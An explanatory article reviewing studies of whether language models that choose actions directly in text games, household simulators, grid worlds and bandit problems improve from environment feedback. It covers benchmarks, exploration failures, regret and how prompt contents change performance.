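# Why language models acting directly as decision-makers struggle to learn from environment feedback

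## What does it mean for a language model to act directly and to learn from feedback?

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large collections of writing to continue a piece of text. Most people know these models as chatbots, but a model can also choose a sequence of actions. A program describes a situation in words, the model replies with an action, and a game, a simulator or a computer system carries it out. The program then puts the result into the next prompt (the text that the model receives) and asks for another action. Engineers call this program the harness. It also keeps the history and passes on the model's actions.

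Choosing well at the start, from general knowledge, is a different ability from choosing better after seeing the results of earlier actions. Models of the GPT-4 generation, from 2023, often made sensible choices but did not reliably improve on them. The strongest models of 2026 do improve over repeated attempts in some settings, though researchers dispute how much of the improvement comes from the feedback.

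### A household task, step by step

Much of the early evidence comes from *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a simulated home. It adds a text version of the 120 rooms in a visual robot simulator, and language models normally play the text version. The six types of task are putting an object somewhere, doing so after cleaning it, after heating it or after cooling it, examining an object under a lamp, and putting two objects in one place. The usual test set has 134 tasks in rooms that do not occur in the training set.

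Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *How Can LLM Guide RL?*, use a typical task as their illustration: clean a cloth and put it on the countertop. The opening observation mentions a cabinet, a drawer, a sink basin and a countertop. No cloth is in sight, so the search has to come first. The candidate actions at this point might be:

- go to cabinet 1
- go to drawer 1
- go to sinkbasin 1
- go to countertop 1

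Later lists would include opening the cabinet, taking the cloth out of it, cleaning the cloth with the sink basin, and putting it on the countertop. After each action, ALFWorld fills in a sentence template, for example to report that the cabinet is now open and holds a cloth. If the action fails or changes nothing, the reply is "Nothing happens". A model that tries to clean the cloth before walking to the sink gets this reply, with no explanation of why the action failed.

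That reply caused problems before anyone used a large language model as the agent. Shridhar and colleagues trained a much smaller text agent, BUTLER, and found that it tended to repeat a failed command because the reply carried no useful information and the agent always picked its top choice. They had it try its next-best commands after a failure, which raised its success rate on text tasks in unfamiliar rooms from 22% to 37%.

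The list of candidates can come from the environment, or the model can write its own commands. The ALFWorld prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) falls between these, giving the model ten skills with blanks to fill in, such as "go to [object]". Shridhar and colleagues counted every way of filling in such blanks and found thousands of possible commands per step in some scenes. They also calculated that an agent writing ten tokens (word pieces) at random would produce a valid command with a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A language model starts out far more likely to produce one because it already writes grammatical commands that mostly suit a kitchen.

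### The vocabulary of the loop

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning by trial and error, has standard terms for all this. Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Models for Decision Making*, give the notation, which looks like this for the cloth task:

- State, sₜ: the situation at step t. The model never sees all of it (the cloth may lie in a closed drawer), so in practice the goal and the history of observations and actions stand in for it.
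- Policy, π(a | s): the probability of choosing action a in state s.
- Reward, rₜ: a number for how good the outcome of step t was, here 1 when the clean cloth lands on the countertop and 0 otherwise.
- Episode, τ = (s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, …): one attempt from start to finish. The record of it is the trajectory. Shridhar and colleagues stopped training episodes after 50 steps.
- Return, R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …: the total reward of the episode, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

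Environment feedback is broader than reward. It includes anything the environment returns after an action, such as the message "Nothing happens" or the observation that there is a cloth in the cabinet.

A language model can serve as a policy with almost no extra work. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Dividing each candidate command's probability by the sum over all candidates gives π(a | s). Many harnesses instead take the command the model writes and, if necessary, match it to the nearest permitted action. In both cases, the model favors some actions before it receives any feedback from this particular house, and these initial preferences are its prior. The prior can be wrong. In the illustration by Zhang and colleagues,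 the model proposes taking a towel when the task calls for a cloth.

### Acting, as opposed to advising

So far the model's own output has been the action. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) call this direct policy modelling in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*. They contrast it with an indirect kind, in which the model produces something that a separate learner uses. In the indirect variant they examine most closely, the model compares two observations and picks the one that shows more progress towards the goal. They train a reward function on many of these judgements, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent then practises until it scores well on that function. For the cloth task, the language model would only have to recognise that holding a clean cloth is closer to the goal than holding a dirty one.

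Language models can also be used in other ways that don't involve choosing the actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes setups in which the model is part of the environment and computes the reward or the next state. Zhang and colleagues use the model's action probabilities to guide a separate planning algorithm. In all these setups, another program can do the learning while the language model stays unchanged. When the model acts directly, no other program does the learning, so any improvement has to show up in the model's own choices.

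### Where feedback can leave a trace

Suppose the model tries to clean the cloth in the wrong spot and receives "Nothing happens". This feedback can affect a later choice only if some record of it remains when the model makes that choice.

The simplest place to put feedback is the prompt. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh et al., 2026) writes the policy as π(a | q, Cₜ), where q is the task description and Cₜ is a text record of the trajectories and rewards of earlier episodes. The model is frozen, meaning that its weights (the numbers that training sets) do not change while it acts. But Cₜ grows with every episode, so the action probabilities can shift. Improvement of this kind is called in-context reinforcement learning.

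Feedback can also be stored outside the model. A program might keep a value estimate, Q(s, a), a learned guess at the total future reward that follows action a in state s. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar method, JitRL, which looks up similar past trajectories and uses them to estimate how much better or worse each action is than the alternatives. It then adjusts the model's output scores before an action is chosen. A file of written lessons is a mixed case because it sits outside the model but affects the next action only when the harness copies it back into the prompt.

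Lastly, feedback can change the model's weights. Reinforcement learning fine-tuning makes actions that led to higher reward more likely, and the effect persists even when the prompt is empty.

A frozen model on its own can use earlier feedback only if that feedback is in its prompt, and the harness controls what the prompt contains. One baseline in Li and colleagues' experiments keeps the dialogue during an episode and deletes it before the next, so even a very capable model can't use what it found out in the first episode during the second.

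### Exploration, regret and credit assignment

The agent gets feedback only on the actions it takes. Exploration means trying actions whose value is uncertain in order to learn about them, such as opening the drawer even though cloths are more often in the cabinet.

The bandit problem isolates this difficulty. An agent repeatedly chooses among a few options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, each with an unknown average reward. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on a version with five buttons. One button gave 1 point with probability 0.6, and the other four with probability 0.4. The models were not told which button was best, and each press showed only that button's reward.

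Regret measures the reward lost by choosing worse arms. If the best arm gives an average reward of m and the arm chosen in round t gives an average of mₜ, regret is the sum of the differences m − mₜ over all rounds. A hundred rounds of choosing an arm that averages 0.4 points, when the best arm averages 0.6, gives a regret of 20 points.

An agent that always favours whatever has worked so far can still fail because it explores too little. Suppose it presses each of the same five buttons once and from then on always presses the one with the highest average reward. The best button gives no reward on its first press 40% of the time. If at least one of the others gives a reward on its first press, which has a probability of 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%, that button's average can never fall back to zero, so the agent never returns to the best one. The agent therefore misses the best button in at least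 about 35% of runs (0.4 × 0.87), however long the game lasts.

Tasks with many steps require credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions caused a later reward or failure. If the agent puts a dirty cloth on the countertop at step 12 and gets no reward, the mistake was walking past the sink several steps earlier. A single reward at the end doesn't show which step caused the failure. The environment's replies along the way give more information, and *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) criticises earlier training methods for largely neglecting them in favour of the final outcome.

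### The claim, and what would refute it

Zhang and colleagues argue against having language models act directly because the models learn from static datasets, are not attuned to the particular environment, and "are unable to modify their policies based on environmental feedback". Elsewhere in the paper they say, more mildly, that the models struggle to refine their strategies. They offer the stronger claim as motivation for their algorithm, not as the result of an experiment designed to test it. Their experiments in ALFWorld and on coding tasks used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

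Whether a language model learns from feedback is best tested by checking whether its choices improve when the results of past actions are in the prompt, and whether those results cause the improvement. The claim that it does not learn is trivially true if learning means changing weights, since a frozen model's weights are fixed by definition, and false if any change in policy counts, since the policy changes whenever the prompt does, as Kwon and colleagues' notation shows.

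A reasonable test of learning from feedback is that later episodes should go better than earlier ones, and also better than the same number of attempts without feedback. (In a bandit problem, each round counts as an episode of one step.) Leaving out the second comparison can be badly misleading, because many studies count a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. An agent that learns nothing and succeeds with probability p on each attempt will still solve the task within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.3, that probability rises from 30% after one attempt to 83% after five.

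Computer programming offers a clean demonstration because a program that fails its tests is a one-step episode with detailed feedback. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave small models up to eight retries on 378 short programming tasks. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 56.6% of the tasks at the first attempt. With retries, it solved 68.8% when it saw its failed program and the test output, but 74.9% when it received only the original task again, so its improvement over the first attempt can't be credited to the feedback. It also solved 68.8% when it saw the failed program and was told only that it was wrong, which means the details in the test output added nothing.

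This does not hold for every model. Verma found no significant difference between feedback and blind retries at 7 billion parameters. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports that up to five attempts with error messages matched or beat five independent attempts for the three stronger of four models, although the two sets of attempts were also sampled with different amounts of randomness. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) found that repair with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was not always better than drawing fresh samples with the same amount of compute, and that it was hard to predict when it would be. Whether feedback helps therefore needs to be measured for each model and each kind of task.

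For longer games, Li and colleagues measure learning gain, which is the average score in the last few episodes minus the average in the first few (two at each end of a five-episode run, three at each end of a ten-episode run). Because it compares averages, it does not reward an agent for one lucky attempt among many. One of their agents has no memory between episodes, so it cannot learn from one to the next and its gain should be close to zero. On a scale of roughly 0 to 100, its gain was +0.3 with the model Kimi K3 and −5.1 with Claude Opus 5. This noise suggests caution about gains of only a few points.

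Even a solid gain can be ambiguous if the task is familiar. Li and colleagues point out that the agent may have worked out a new rule from the feedback, or the feedback may only have triggered a rule the model had already learned in training. For example, a model would already have learned from internet text that a cloth that needs washing goes in the sink. Their games avoid this problem by using rules that nobody would guess. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while hard work does not.

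## How well do language models choose among candidate actions before any feedback?

A language model that has never acted in a particular game still has a prior, the action preferences it learned in training. Only the first action of the first episode reflects that prior alone. Researchers nearly always report a score for a whole episode, during which the model sees the result of each action before it picks the next, so the scores also reflect some use of feedback. The scores don't reflect practice from earlier episodes, because the model starts with no record of them.

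From 2023 onwards, language models often scored well under these conditions, but their scores depended heavily on what the prompt included and how familiar the game was.

### ChatGPT plays Zork

*Zork I* is a text adventure from around 1980 in which the player collects treasures in an underground empire. In *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (Tsai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a person copied each of the game's descriptions into ChatGPT and typed its choice back into the game. The prompt also listed the valid actions. The list came from Jericho, which combines a collection of text adventures written for human players with software that can work out which commands a game will accept. Without the list, ChatGPT often refused to suggest an action.

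ChatGPT made a sensible first move in the text game *Zork*. Offered four actions, it chose to open a mailbox, reasoning that the mailbox might hold something useful and that looking carried little risk. Over the whole game, though, it scored 10 of 350 points, or 15 when the prompt reminded it of its previous action. NAIL, a program that follows hand-written rules and had no training on *Zork*, scored 10.3. Three reinforcement learning agents that had played *Zork* thousands of times scored between 32.6 and 38.8.

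ChatGPT reached 35 points, and 40 with the reminders, only when a person stepped in each time it stopped choosing actions and began to produce nonsense. In one of these interventions, the person told it that the list contained directions other than "up", which is a hint about what to do. Tsai and colleagues describe ChatGPT as competitive with existing systems, but without help it was competitive only with NAIL.

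They also tested whether ChatGPT knew where its actions would lead. They gave it the first 70 steps of a correct walkthrough and then asked where certain moves would take the player. It answered 75% of one-step questions correctly when the walkthrough contained the move, but 29% when the question reversed a move from the walkthrough. For two-step questions, the figures were 50% and 10%. When they asked at each of the 70 steps what the player's next goal should be, it gave a good answer 17 times. A model can evidently pick a plausible action from a list without knowing how the locations around it connect.

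### Putting things where they belong

*TextWorld Commonsense* suits a language model much better. The player tidies a house by putting each object in its usual place, such as a dirty shirt in the washing machine. *Utilizing GPT-4 to Solve TextWorld Commonsense Games Efficiently* (Zhuo and Murata, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on five games at each of three difficulty levels. The prompt contained a human player's walkthrough of another game, the actions taken so far, the available actions and an instruction to think step by step.

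GPT-4 Turbo earned every available point in the easy and medium games and 70% of the points in the hard ones, using at most 20 actions. The best earlier agent, which had trained for 100 episodes and could take 50 actions, had scored 96% in the easy games, 85% in the medium ones and 57% in the hard ones. GPT-3.5 with the same prompt matched GPT-4 Turbo in the easy games but scored only 18% in the hard ones.

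Feedback made a visible difference in the hard games, where the objects can be spread over two rooms. The game announces a point when an object is put in the right place, but otherwise only confirms where the object now is. Zhuo and Murata had the harness make this explicit by adding "Right position" or "Wrong position, you should put it somewhere else, maybe the other room". Without these additions, the score in the hard games fell from 70% to 52%, below that of the older agent.

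In one game, GPT-4 Turbo put milk on a patio table and got the "wrong position" message. It reasoned that milk needs refrigeration, walked to the kitchen and put the milk in the fridge. Within a single episode, this is a counterexample to the claim that such models cannot adjust to feedback. The adjustment was fairly easy, however, because the model did not have to learn from the game that milk belongs in a fridge, and the added sentence contained both an interpretation of the game's reply and a hint about where to look next. The gain of 18 percentage points also amounts to only about six objects, since each game was run once and had at most seven objects.

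Even the clearer message did not always stop the model from repeating a mistake. In another game, the model put clean socks in a shoe cabinet, received the "wrong position" message, took them out and put them straight back. Its written reasoning included the possibility that the message had been about a different item.

### An average of 88%, with tools

The most impressive result from this period is GPT-3.5's average score of 88% across four kinds of text game. In *Large Language Models Are Neurosymbolic Reasoners*, Fang, Deng and colleagues (2024) gave the model a list of valid actions at each step, including calls to four helper programs: a calculator, a route finder, a sorter and a store of common-sense facts. GPT-3.5 scored 100% in the arithmetic games, 86% in the map-reading games, 71% in the sorting games and 94% in a version of *TextWorld Commonsense*.

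Much of that performance came from the fact store and the hand-written rules in the prompt. A query to the fact store about a clean brown shirt returns that the shirt belongs in the wardrobe, which is the answer to that part of the game. The rules were specific to each game, such as that the player must take an object before putting it in the box. Without them, the average fell to 67% and the sorting score halved to 35%. Fang and colleagues say they wrote the rules because the agent could not feasibly work them out through interaction alone. They did not test this, but their decision shows that researchers who were getting good results from these models already assumed the models would not learn the rules from feedback.

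GPT-4 raised the average only slightly, to 91%, and did worse than GPT-3.5 in the common-sense game (71% against 94%). A much smaller model trained to imitate expert play averaged 99% with the same tools.

### How far this was from GPT-2

A few years earlier, language models could barely play such games. *Language Model-In-The-Loop* (Vaithilingam Sudhakar, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-2, a 2019 model, fine-tuned on about 217,000 moves from transcripts of people playing text adventures. At each step the agent took GPT-2's most probable command. It scored zero in seven of ten Jericho games and averaged 1.1% of the maximum score. Further training on moves from the games themselves left the average at 1.1%.

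GPT-2 was much better at suggesting commands than at choosing among them. When it only proposed commands and a small reinforcement learning network picked among them, the average rose to 20.1%. In *Zork I*, the score rose from 3.3 points to 30.7. The proposals must often have included a useful command that GPT-2 did not rank first.

GPT-2 had to write its own commands, while ChatGPT picked from a list that the game had already checked, so some of the improvement from GPT-2 to ChatGPT comes from the list rather than from better choices of action.

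### GPT-4o in four environments

All the games so far use actions that people would naturally put into words. Klissarov and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a wider range:

- MiniWob-Hard: five difficult web-page tasks, including ticking boxes and using an autocomplete field. The model can type text or click on a named element of the page.
- Wordle: guessing a hidden word from a list of 200, with coloured clues after each guess.
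- NetHack: a long dungeon game in which the player sees only part of the map and the dungeon changes from game to game.
- MetaWorld: a simulated robot that has to open a drawer, for example. The actions are small, frequent movements, expressed as numbers.

To help GPT-4o choose good actions, the prompt described the task and the episode so far and showed example trajectories with suitable actions. GPT-4o reasoned step by step, proposed an action, then checked it for problems and revised it several times. Using all these techniques together worked better than leaving any of them out.

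One study compared GPT-4o with an indirect method, in which a reinforcement learning agent trains on a language model's judgements of progress. GPT-4o matched the indirect method in only one of the four environments, MiniWob-Hard. The indirect method worked well in all four, although its judgements came from Llama 3 and PaliGemma, open models less capable than GPT-4o.

Klissarov and colleagues connect GPT-4o's one success with the coarseness of the actions. Clicking a named button is a meaningful step that written instructions might include, and a model trained on text has read many instructions. A robot movement is a row of numbers whose effect depends on where the arm is, so a model can know how drawers open without knowing which numbers will open a particular drawer.

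They also found that the language model often couldn't predict what an action would do. When asked to write out the next observation, it was right 65% of the time in MiniWob-Hard, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack. It could not attempt this in MetaWorld, where the observations are images. A model that cannot predict the results of actions can only choose the action that sounds most appropriate. In their view, this helps explain the weak results in NetHack and MetaWorld, but something else must have contributed in Wordle.

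Judging progress avoids much of this difficulty because it does not require knowing which action causes the progress. In a small grid world with a key, a door and a goal, the judgements rewarded picking up the key and opening the door. An agent trained on them succeeded after a fraction of the steps needed by an agent rewarded only at the goal.

Still, the comparison is uneven, because the reinforcement learning agent could learn by trial and error what each action does, while GPT-4o had to act without any training in the environment. The results show that a language model's judgement combined with practice works better than a language model acting without practice, but it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the judgement and how much from the practice.

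### What a list of actions gives away

Giving a model a list of the actions the environment will accept turns writing a command into a multiple-choice question. Two papers measured how much this helps, and each ran one model with and without the list. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan et al., 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in ALFWorld, the simulated home. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) tested Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, on the cooking games in its suite of text adventures.

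| Model and game | Measure | With list | Without list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ALFWorld (Che and colleagues) | Success in a single attempt | 11.5% | 0.02% |
| Same | At least one success in 64 attempts | 56.2% | 1.1% |
| Same | Steps in which no action was carried out | 63% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B, cooking games (Cui and colleagues) | Average score | 39% | 18% |

Without a list of valid commands, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly ever produced one that ALFWorld would carry out, so it could make little use of what it knew about kitchens. Even with the list, most of its steps accomplished nothing.

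With 64 attempts per task, the model solved only 56% of the tasks. If every task had the same 11.5% chance of success per attempt, 64 independent attempts would solve over 99.9% of them, so the model's successes must have been concentrated in some of the tasks. On many of the others, its prior favored the wrong actions so consistently that retrying without feedback did not help. Learning from feedback would matter most on those tasks.

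A list of candidate actions can also reveal what the player is supposed to find out. In ALFWorld, the command to take bowl 1 from cabinet 4 appears only if the bowl is there and the player can reach it. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, wrote a simple script without a language model. The script visits the places where the target object was most common in the training games, checks the list for a command to take it, and then follows a fixed routine for that type of task. It solved all 134 games in the usual test set without reading any observations. When Chen and Chen added false "take" commands to the list at every location, its success rate dropped to 18.7%.

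Trained language models benefit from the same leak. One Qwen2.5-7B model trained on ALFWorld with reinforcement learning solved 91.8% of the test games normally and 74.6% when Chen and Chen blanked out every observation. A high ALFWorld score is therefore weak evidence that a model uses its observations when it is also given a list of candidate actions.

The strongest recent models can solve tasks like these without the list. Cui and colleagues ran twelve ALFWorld games without it, allowing up to 100 steps, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 solved them all. The Jericho games remain harder. GPT-6 Astra earned 24.9% of the points in 100 steps and 66.9% in 500, while a human-style walkthrough would earn 58.2% and 95.8%.

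### Familiar games and shared habits

Some of those Jericho points come from memory. In 2023 ChatGPT could describe the aim of *Zork*, but when Tsai and colleagues asked for a walkthrough, it made one up in which the mailbox contained a lantern. GPT-6 Astra remembers the game far better. On its first step, its reasoning summary included the sentence "I know the classic walkthrough". Cui and colleagues think that earlier models also remembered parts of such games but got lost after a death or another surprise, whereas GPT-6 Astra returns to the remembered sequence. That recovery requires some response to feedback, but the plan itself came from training.

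Common sense can inflate a score in much the same way, even in a game the model has never seen. *TextWorld Commonsense* had people confirm that each object's "correct" place matched common sense, so the game rewards agreement with ordinary human habits, which a language model has learned from text. The model's high score shows that its prior fits the game, but not what it would do if the correct place for milk were the wardrobe.

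Klissarov and colleagues changed the meaning of the colours in Wordle and called the result Eldrow. In ordinary Wordle, the language model's judgements of progress had tracked the true value of each position almost perfectly. In Eldrow, they tracked it very poorly. Adding hints about the new rules to the prompt restored their accuracy, so the model could use an unfamiliar rule once it had an explanation.

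Other experiments suggest that familiarity matters less than one might expect. Unlike *Zork*, which is a story with a fixed solution, a game defined by its rules can be disguised without changing its structure. For example, tic-tac-toe is equivalent to taking turns to claim numbers from 1 to 9 until one player holds three that add up to 15. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports that models played disguised versions of simple games about as well as the originals. However, the models often named the underlying game in their reasoning, so the disguise was imperfect.

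*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tests a different task, predicting the game state several steps ahead, in 35 games. Replacing the terms in the rules with other words or symbols made the predictions only mildly worse. Random strings worsened them least and dictionary words most, presumably because the words' usual meanings interfered. In both sets of experiments the prompt stated the rules in full, so the models did not have to learn any of them from the results of their actions.

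## Do models choose better once the results of their actions are in the prompt?

In a bandit problem, stated rules and common sense don't help a model tell which button is best, so it can learn this only from the rewards. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested three frozen models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, on their five-button game, in which one button gives a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40% of the time. In every round, the prompt described the game and gave the history so far, and the model chose the next button.

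Most runs lasted 100 rounds. Every round needs a separate call to the model, which made the experiment expensive, and each prompt got only 10 runs with GPT-4 and 20 with GPT-3.5. With so few runs, luck swamps the differences in total reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted two patterns of play that lead to poor results in longer games:

- A suffix failure is a run in which the model never presses the best button after a certain round, usually the halfway point. The model then gets no new information about that button, so a longer game would not help.
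- A uniform-like failure is a run in which the model keeps pressing all the buttons about equally often, and so makes little use of what it has found out.

Three simple algorithms serve as a comparison. The greedy rule, which tries each button once and then always picks the one with the highest average reward so far, had suffix failures in 48% of runs. Two standard bandit algorithms that explore, UCB (upper confidence bound) and Thompson sampling, had suffix failures in 2% and 1% of runs, respectively. GPT-4 with the plainest prompt had them in 50% of runs, and in more than 60% when the game lasted 500 rounds.

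### How one unlucky press can shut out the best button

This can happen in a game with two buttons, where A pays 1 point with probability 0.6 and B pays 1 point with probability 0.5. In 20% of games (0.4 × 0.5), A pays nothing in round 1 and B pays in round 2. B's average then stays above 0, as in the five-button game, while A's stays at 0, so the greedy rule never presses A again.

The model loses an average of 0.1 points in each further round, or about 5 points over 50 rounds and 50 points over 500. Across all games, lucky and unlucky, the expected regret is at least about 0.02 points per round (0.2 × 0.1). Total regret therefore grows in proportion to the length of the game, which is called "linear regret". A good learner's regret grows more slowly because its mistakes become rarer.

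UCB avoids the trap by adding a bonus to each button's average. In the most common version, a button's score is its average reward plus √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the agent has pressed that button. Suppose B pays nothing in round 3 and pays again in round 4:

| Rounds so far | A's record | B's record | A's score | B's score | Greedy rule presses | UCB presses |
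|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1.18 | 2.18 | B | B |
| 3 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1.48 | 1.55 | B | B |
| 4 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 3 | 1.67 | 1.63 | B | A |

In round 5, UCB chooses A again, even though A has never produced a reward. The bonus for A grows as long as the agent presses only B, so UCB always returns to A eventually. A language model has no such formula built in, so it will try A again only if its reading of the prompt gives it a reason to.

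### The one prompt that worked

Krishnamurthy and colleagues built 32 prompts by combining five either-or choices. The game was about pressing buttons or showing advertisements, and the wording was either neutral or hinted at the need to balance exploration and exploitation (using the best option found so far). The history was given as a list of every round or as a summary. The model had to name one option or give a probability for each, and it either answered at once or reasoned step by step first.

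GPT-4 was too expensive to run on all of them, so it got a selection. These are its results in the five-button game when it had to name one button:

| Prompt | Runs with a suffix failure |
|---|---|
| Plainest version | 50% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 50% |
| With a summarised history | 60% |
| With a hint to explore | 70% |
| With all three | 30% |
| With all three and a second reminder to reason | 0% |

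The reminder mattered because GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning when only the opening instructions asked for it. With 10 runs per row, the differences among the first four rows mean little. Two prompts that asked for probabilities also had no suffix failures, but GPT-4 pressed all the buttons almost equally often for the whole game. Only the prompt in the last row avoided both kinds of failure with GPT-4, and no prompt did so with GPT-3.5 or Llama 2.

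The summary gave the number of presses and the average reward for each button, which is all a good bandit algorithm needs from the history when the odds never change. With the summary, GPT-4 did not have to count and average over a long list. The summary also showed clearly which buttons had been pressed only a few times.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that the summary was essential, but their direct test of this is weak. They ran the successful prompt 40 more times for 200 rounds, then did the same with a version that replaced the summary with a full list of rounds. Suffix failures occurred in about one run with the summary (3%) and five without it (12%). If the two prompts were equally good, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in five. The median reward was higher without the summary, although a median may not reflect a minority of runs in which the model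 never finds the best button.

*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) provides better evidence because it removes the need to explore. Each model received a finished list of rewards for five buttons and was asked which button to press next. The correct answer was the button with the highest average reward. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made more mistakes as the list grew longer and as the top two averages came closer together, while GPT-5-mini was right every time. GPT-4 evidently had trouble reading the raw record, which would explain why a summary helped it. Newer models no longer need that help in a game this simple.

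Many decisions can't be summarized by a single average per option. Harris and Slivkins also tested contextual bandits, in which the best option depends on the situation. In one of these puzzles, the situations were objects in a room and the actions were things to do with them. GPT-5.2 chose correctly less often than linear regression, a standard statistical method that fits a straight-line relationship. The regression was right about 70% of the time, even though the true relationship was not a straight line.

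### When feedback made small models worse

In the bandit experiments, the model always saw some record of its rewards. *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making* (Yang, Leitner and Burke, 2025) started with no record and added feedback one piece at a time. The tasks were Markov decision processes, in which each action changes the situation the agent faces next. The agent had to reach a goal square in MiniGrid, a simple grid world, by turning left, turning right or moving forward. Two of the grids, 5 × 5 and 16 × 16 squares, had no obstacles. The third was 9 × 9 and had a wall with a gap in it.

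The experiments used two small models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion). The basic prompt contained the instructions and a map of the current position. Each row of the table adds to the prompt in the row above. The figures are the percentage of 100 episodes in which the agent reached the goal within 100 steps, with Llama first and Qwen second.

| Prompt | 5 × 5 | 16 × 16 | 9 × 9 with wall |
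|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and map | 98 / 80 | 98 / 100 | 31 / 29 |
| + step-by-step reasoning | 98 / 92 | 94 / 97 | 36 / 35 |
| + last action and the change it made | 96 / 0 | 64 / 82 | 22 / 0 |
| + reward for the last action | 93 / 63 | 63 / 89 | 18 / 0 |
| + steps taken and total reward so far | 95 / 61 | 79 / 99 | 30 / 10 |
| + the model's summary of its own strategy | 33 / 88 | 0 / 69 | 0 / 20 |

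Llama with the fullest prompt did worse in all three grids than an agent that moved at random, which reached the goal in 44%, 11% and 6% of episodes. When Llama's summary of its strategy also carried over from one episode to the next, Llama succeeded in 9% of episodes in the smallest grid and none in the other two. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent reached the goal every time, but only after 30,000 to 3 million training steps.

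Yang and colleagues think that the extra text distracts the models from what matters, and that the strategy summaries were probably misleading or irrelevant. They did not test this explanation. The extra text also did not always lower success. Adding the step count and the total reward raised Llama's success in the large grid from 63% to 79%, and Qwen's from 89% to 99%.

The prompts suggest some more specific reasons. The line about the last action included the maps from before and after the move, so together with the current map the model saw three maps, one of them out of date. The line about reward was almost useless because MiniGrid gives a reward only when the agent reaches the goal. Until then, the line showed zero at every step, whether or not the agent was getting closer.

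Llama's largest drop, from 79% to 0% in the large grid, came with the strategy summary, which the model wrote and which therefore isn't feedback from the environment. Qwen's largest drop, from 92% to 0% in the smallest grid, did come with real feedback, the line about its last action. In the two open grids, the map already contained everything the agent needed, so feedback had little to add. These results show that extra text about past actions can harm a small model, but they are weak evidence that a capable model cannot learn from feedback it needs.

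### GPT-4 as an online learner

Park, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* that GPT-4 used past results rather well. In their main tests, the model chose between two actions for 25 rounds by giving a probability for each. Each action had a loss between 0 and 10 that changed from round to round. After each round, the model saw the losses of both actions, which is called full-information feedback. This makes exploration unnecessary, so the tests measure only how well a model uses the results it sees.

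Their regret compares the model with the best single action in hindsight:

Regret(T) = Σₜ Σₐ πₜ(a) ℓₜ(a) − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a)

Here πₜ(a) is the probability the model gave to action a in round t, and ℓₜ(a) is that action's loss. A learner is "no-regret" if its regret always grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

To check this with a limited number of rounds, Park and colleagues fitted a curve of the form Tᵇ to the regret. If b is below 1, regret grows slower than linearly. GPT-4's exponents were 0.65 and 0.63 for two kinds of random losses, 0.55 for losses that rose or fell steadily, and 0.35 for losses that moved in waves. GPT-3.5's were between 0.72 and 0.95. GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than two standard algorithms with proven guarantees. In its written reasoning, it tended to sum or average past losses and spread its probability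 over both actions, as those algorithms do.

GPT-4 failed when the losses were designed to mislead it. In one sequence, the low-loss action and the high-loss action swapped places every round. GPT-4 recognized the pattern when it was exact, but when Park and colleagues added noise to the losses, its regret exponent rose to 1.96. In another test, whichever action GPT-4 gave the higher probability received a loss of 10, and the other received 0. A model that puts all its probability on one action in each round of this test loses 250 points in 25 rounds, while always choosing the better of the two actions would have lost at most 125. In this test, the exponent was 1.13 for GPT-4 and 1.08 for GPT-4 Turbo, a later version.

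One result limits the case for summaries. In a task where the losses alternated for a while and then one action became permanently bad, GPT-4 had much lower regret with the full history than with a summary of total losses, which left out the important order of events. A summary loses nothing useful in a bandit problem with fixed odds, because the order is irrelevant there.

To repair these failures, Park and colleagues propose training on regret itself. Ordinary training for decisions needs examples labelled with the right action. Their "regret-loss" needs only sequences of losses, because it can calculate afterwards how much better the best single action would have done. Ideally, training would minimise the regret on the worst possible sequence, but finding that sequence is too hard. They sample N sequences instead, calculate the regret Rⱼ on each, and minimise the expected value of

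Σⱼ h(Rⱼ) f(Rⱼ, k) / Σⱼ f(Rⱼ, k)

The function h turns regret into a penalty, for example by squaring it. The weight f(Rⱼ, k) can be Rⱼ raised to the power k, so a large k makes the sequences with the highest regret count most. For a very simple one-layer network, the best solution provably amounts to a known no-regret algorithm, which keeps a running total of each action's losses and gradually moves away from actions with high totals.

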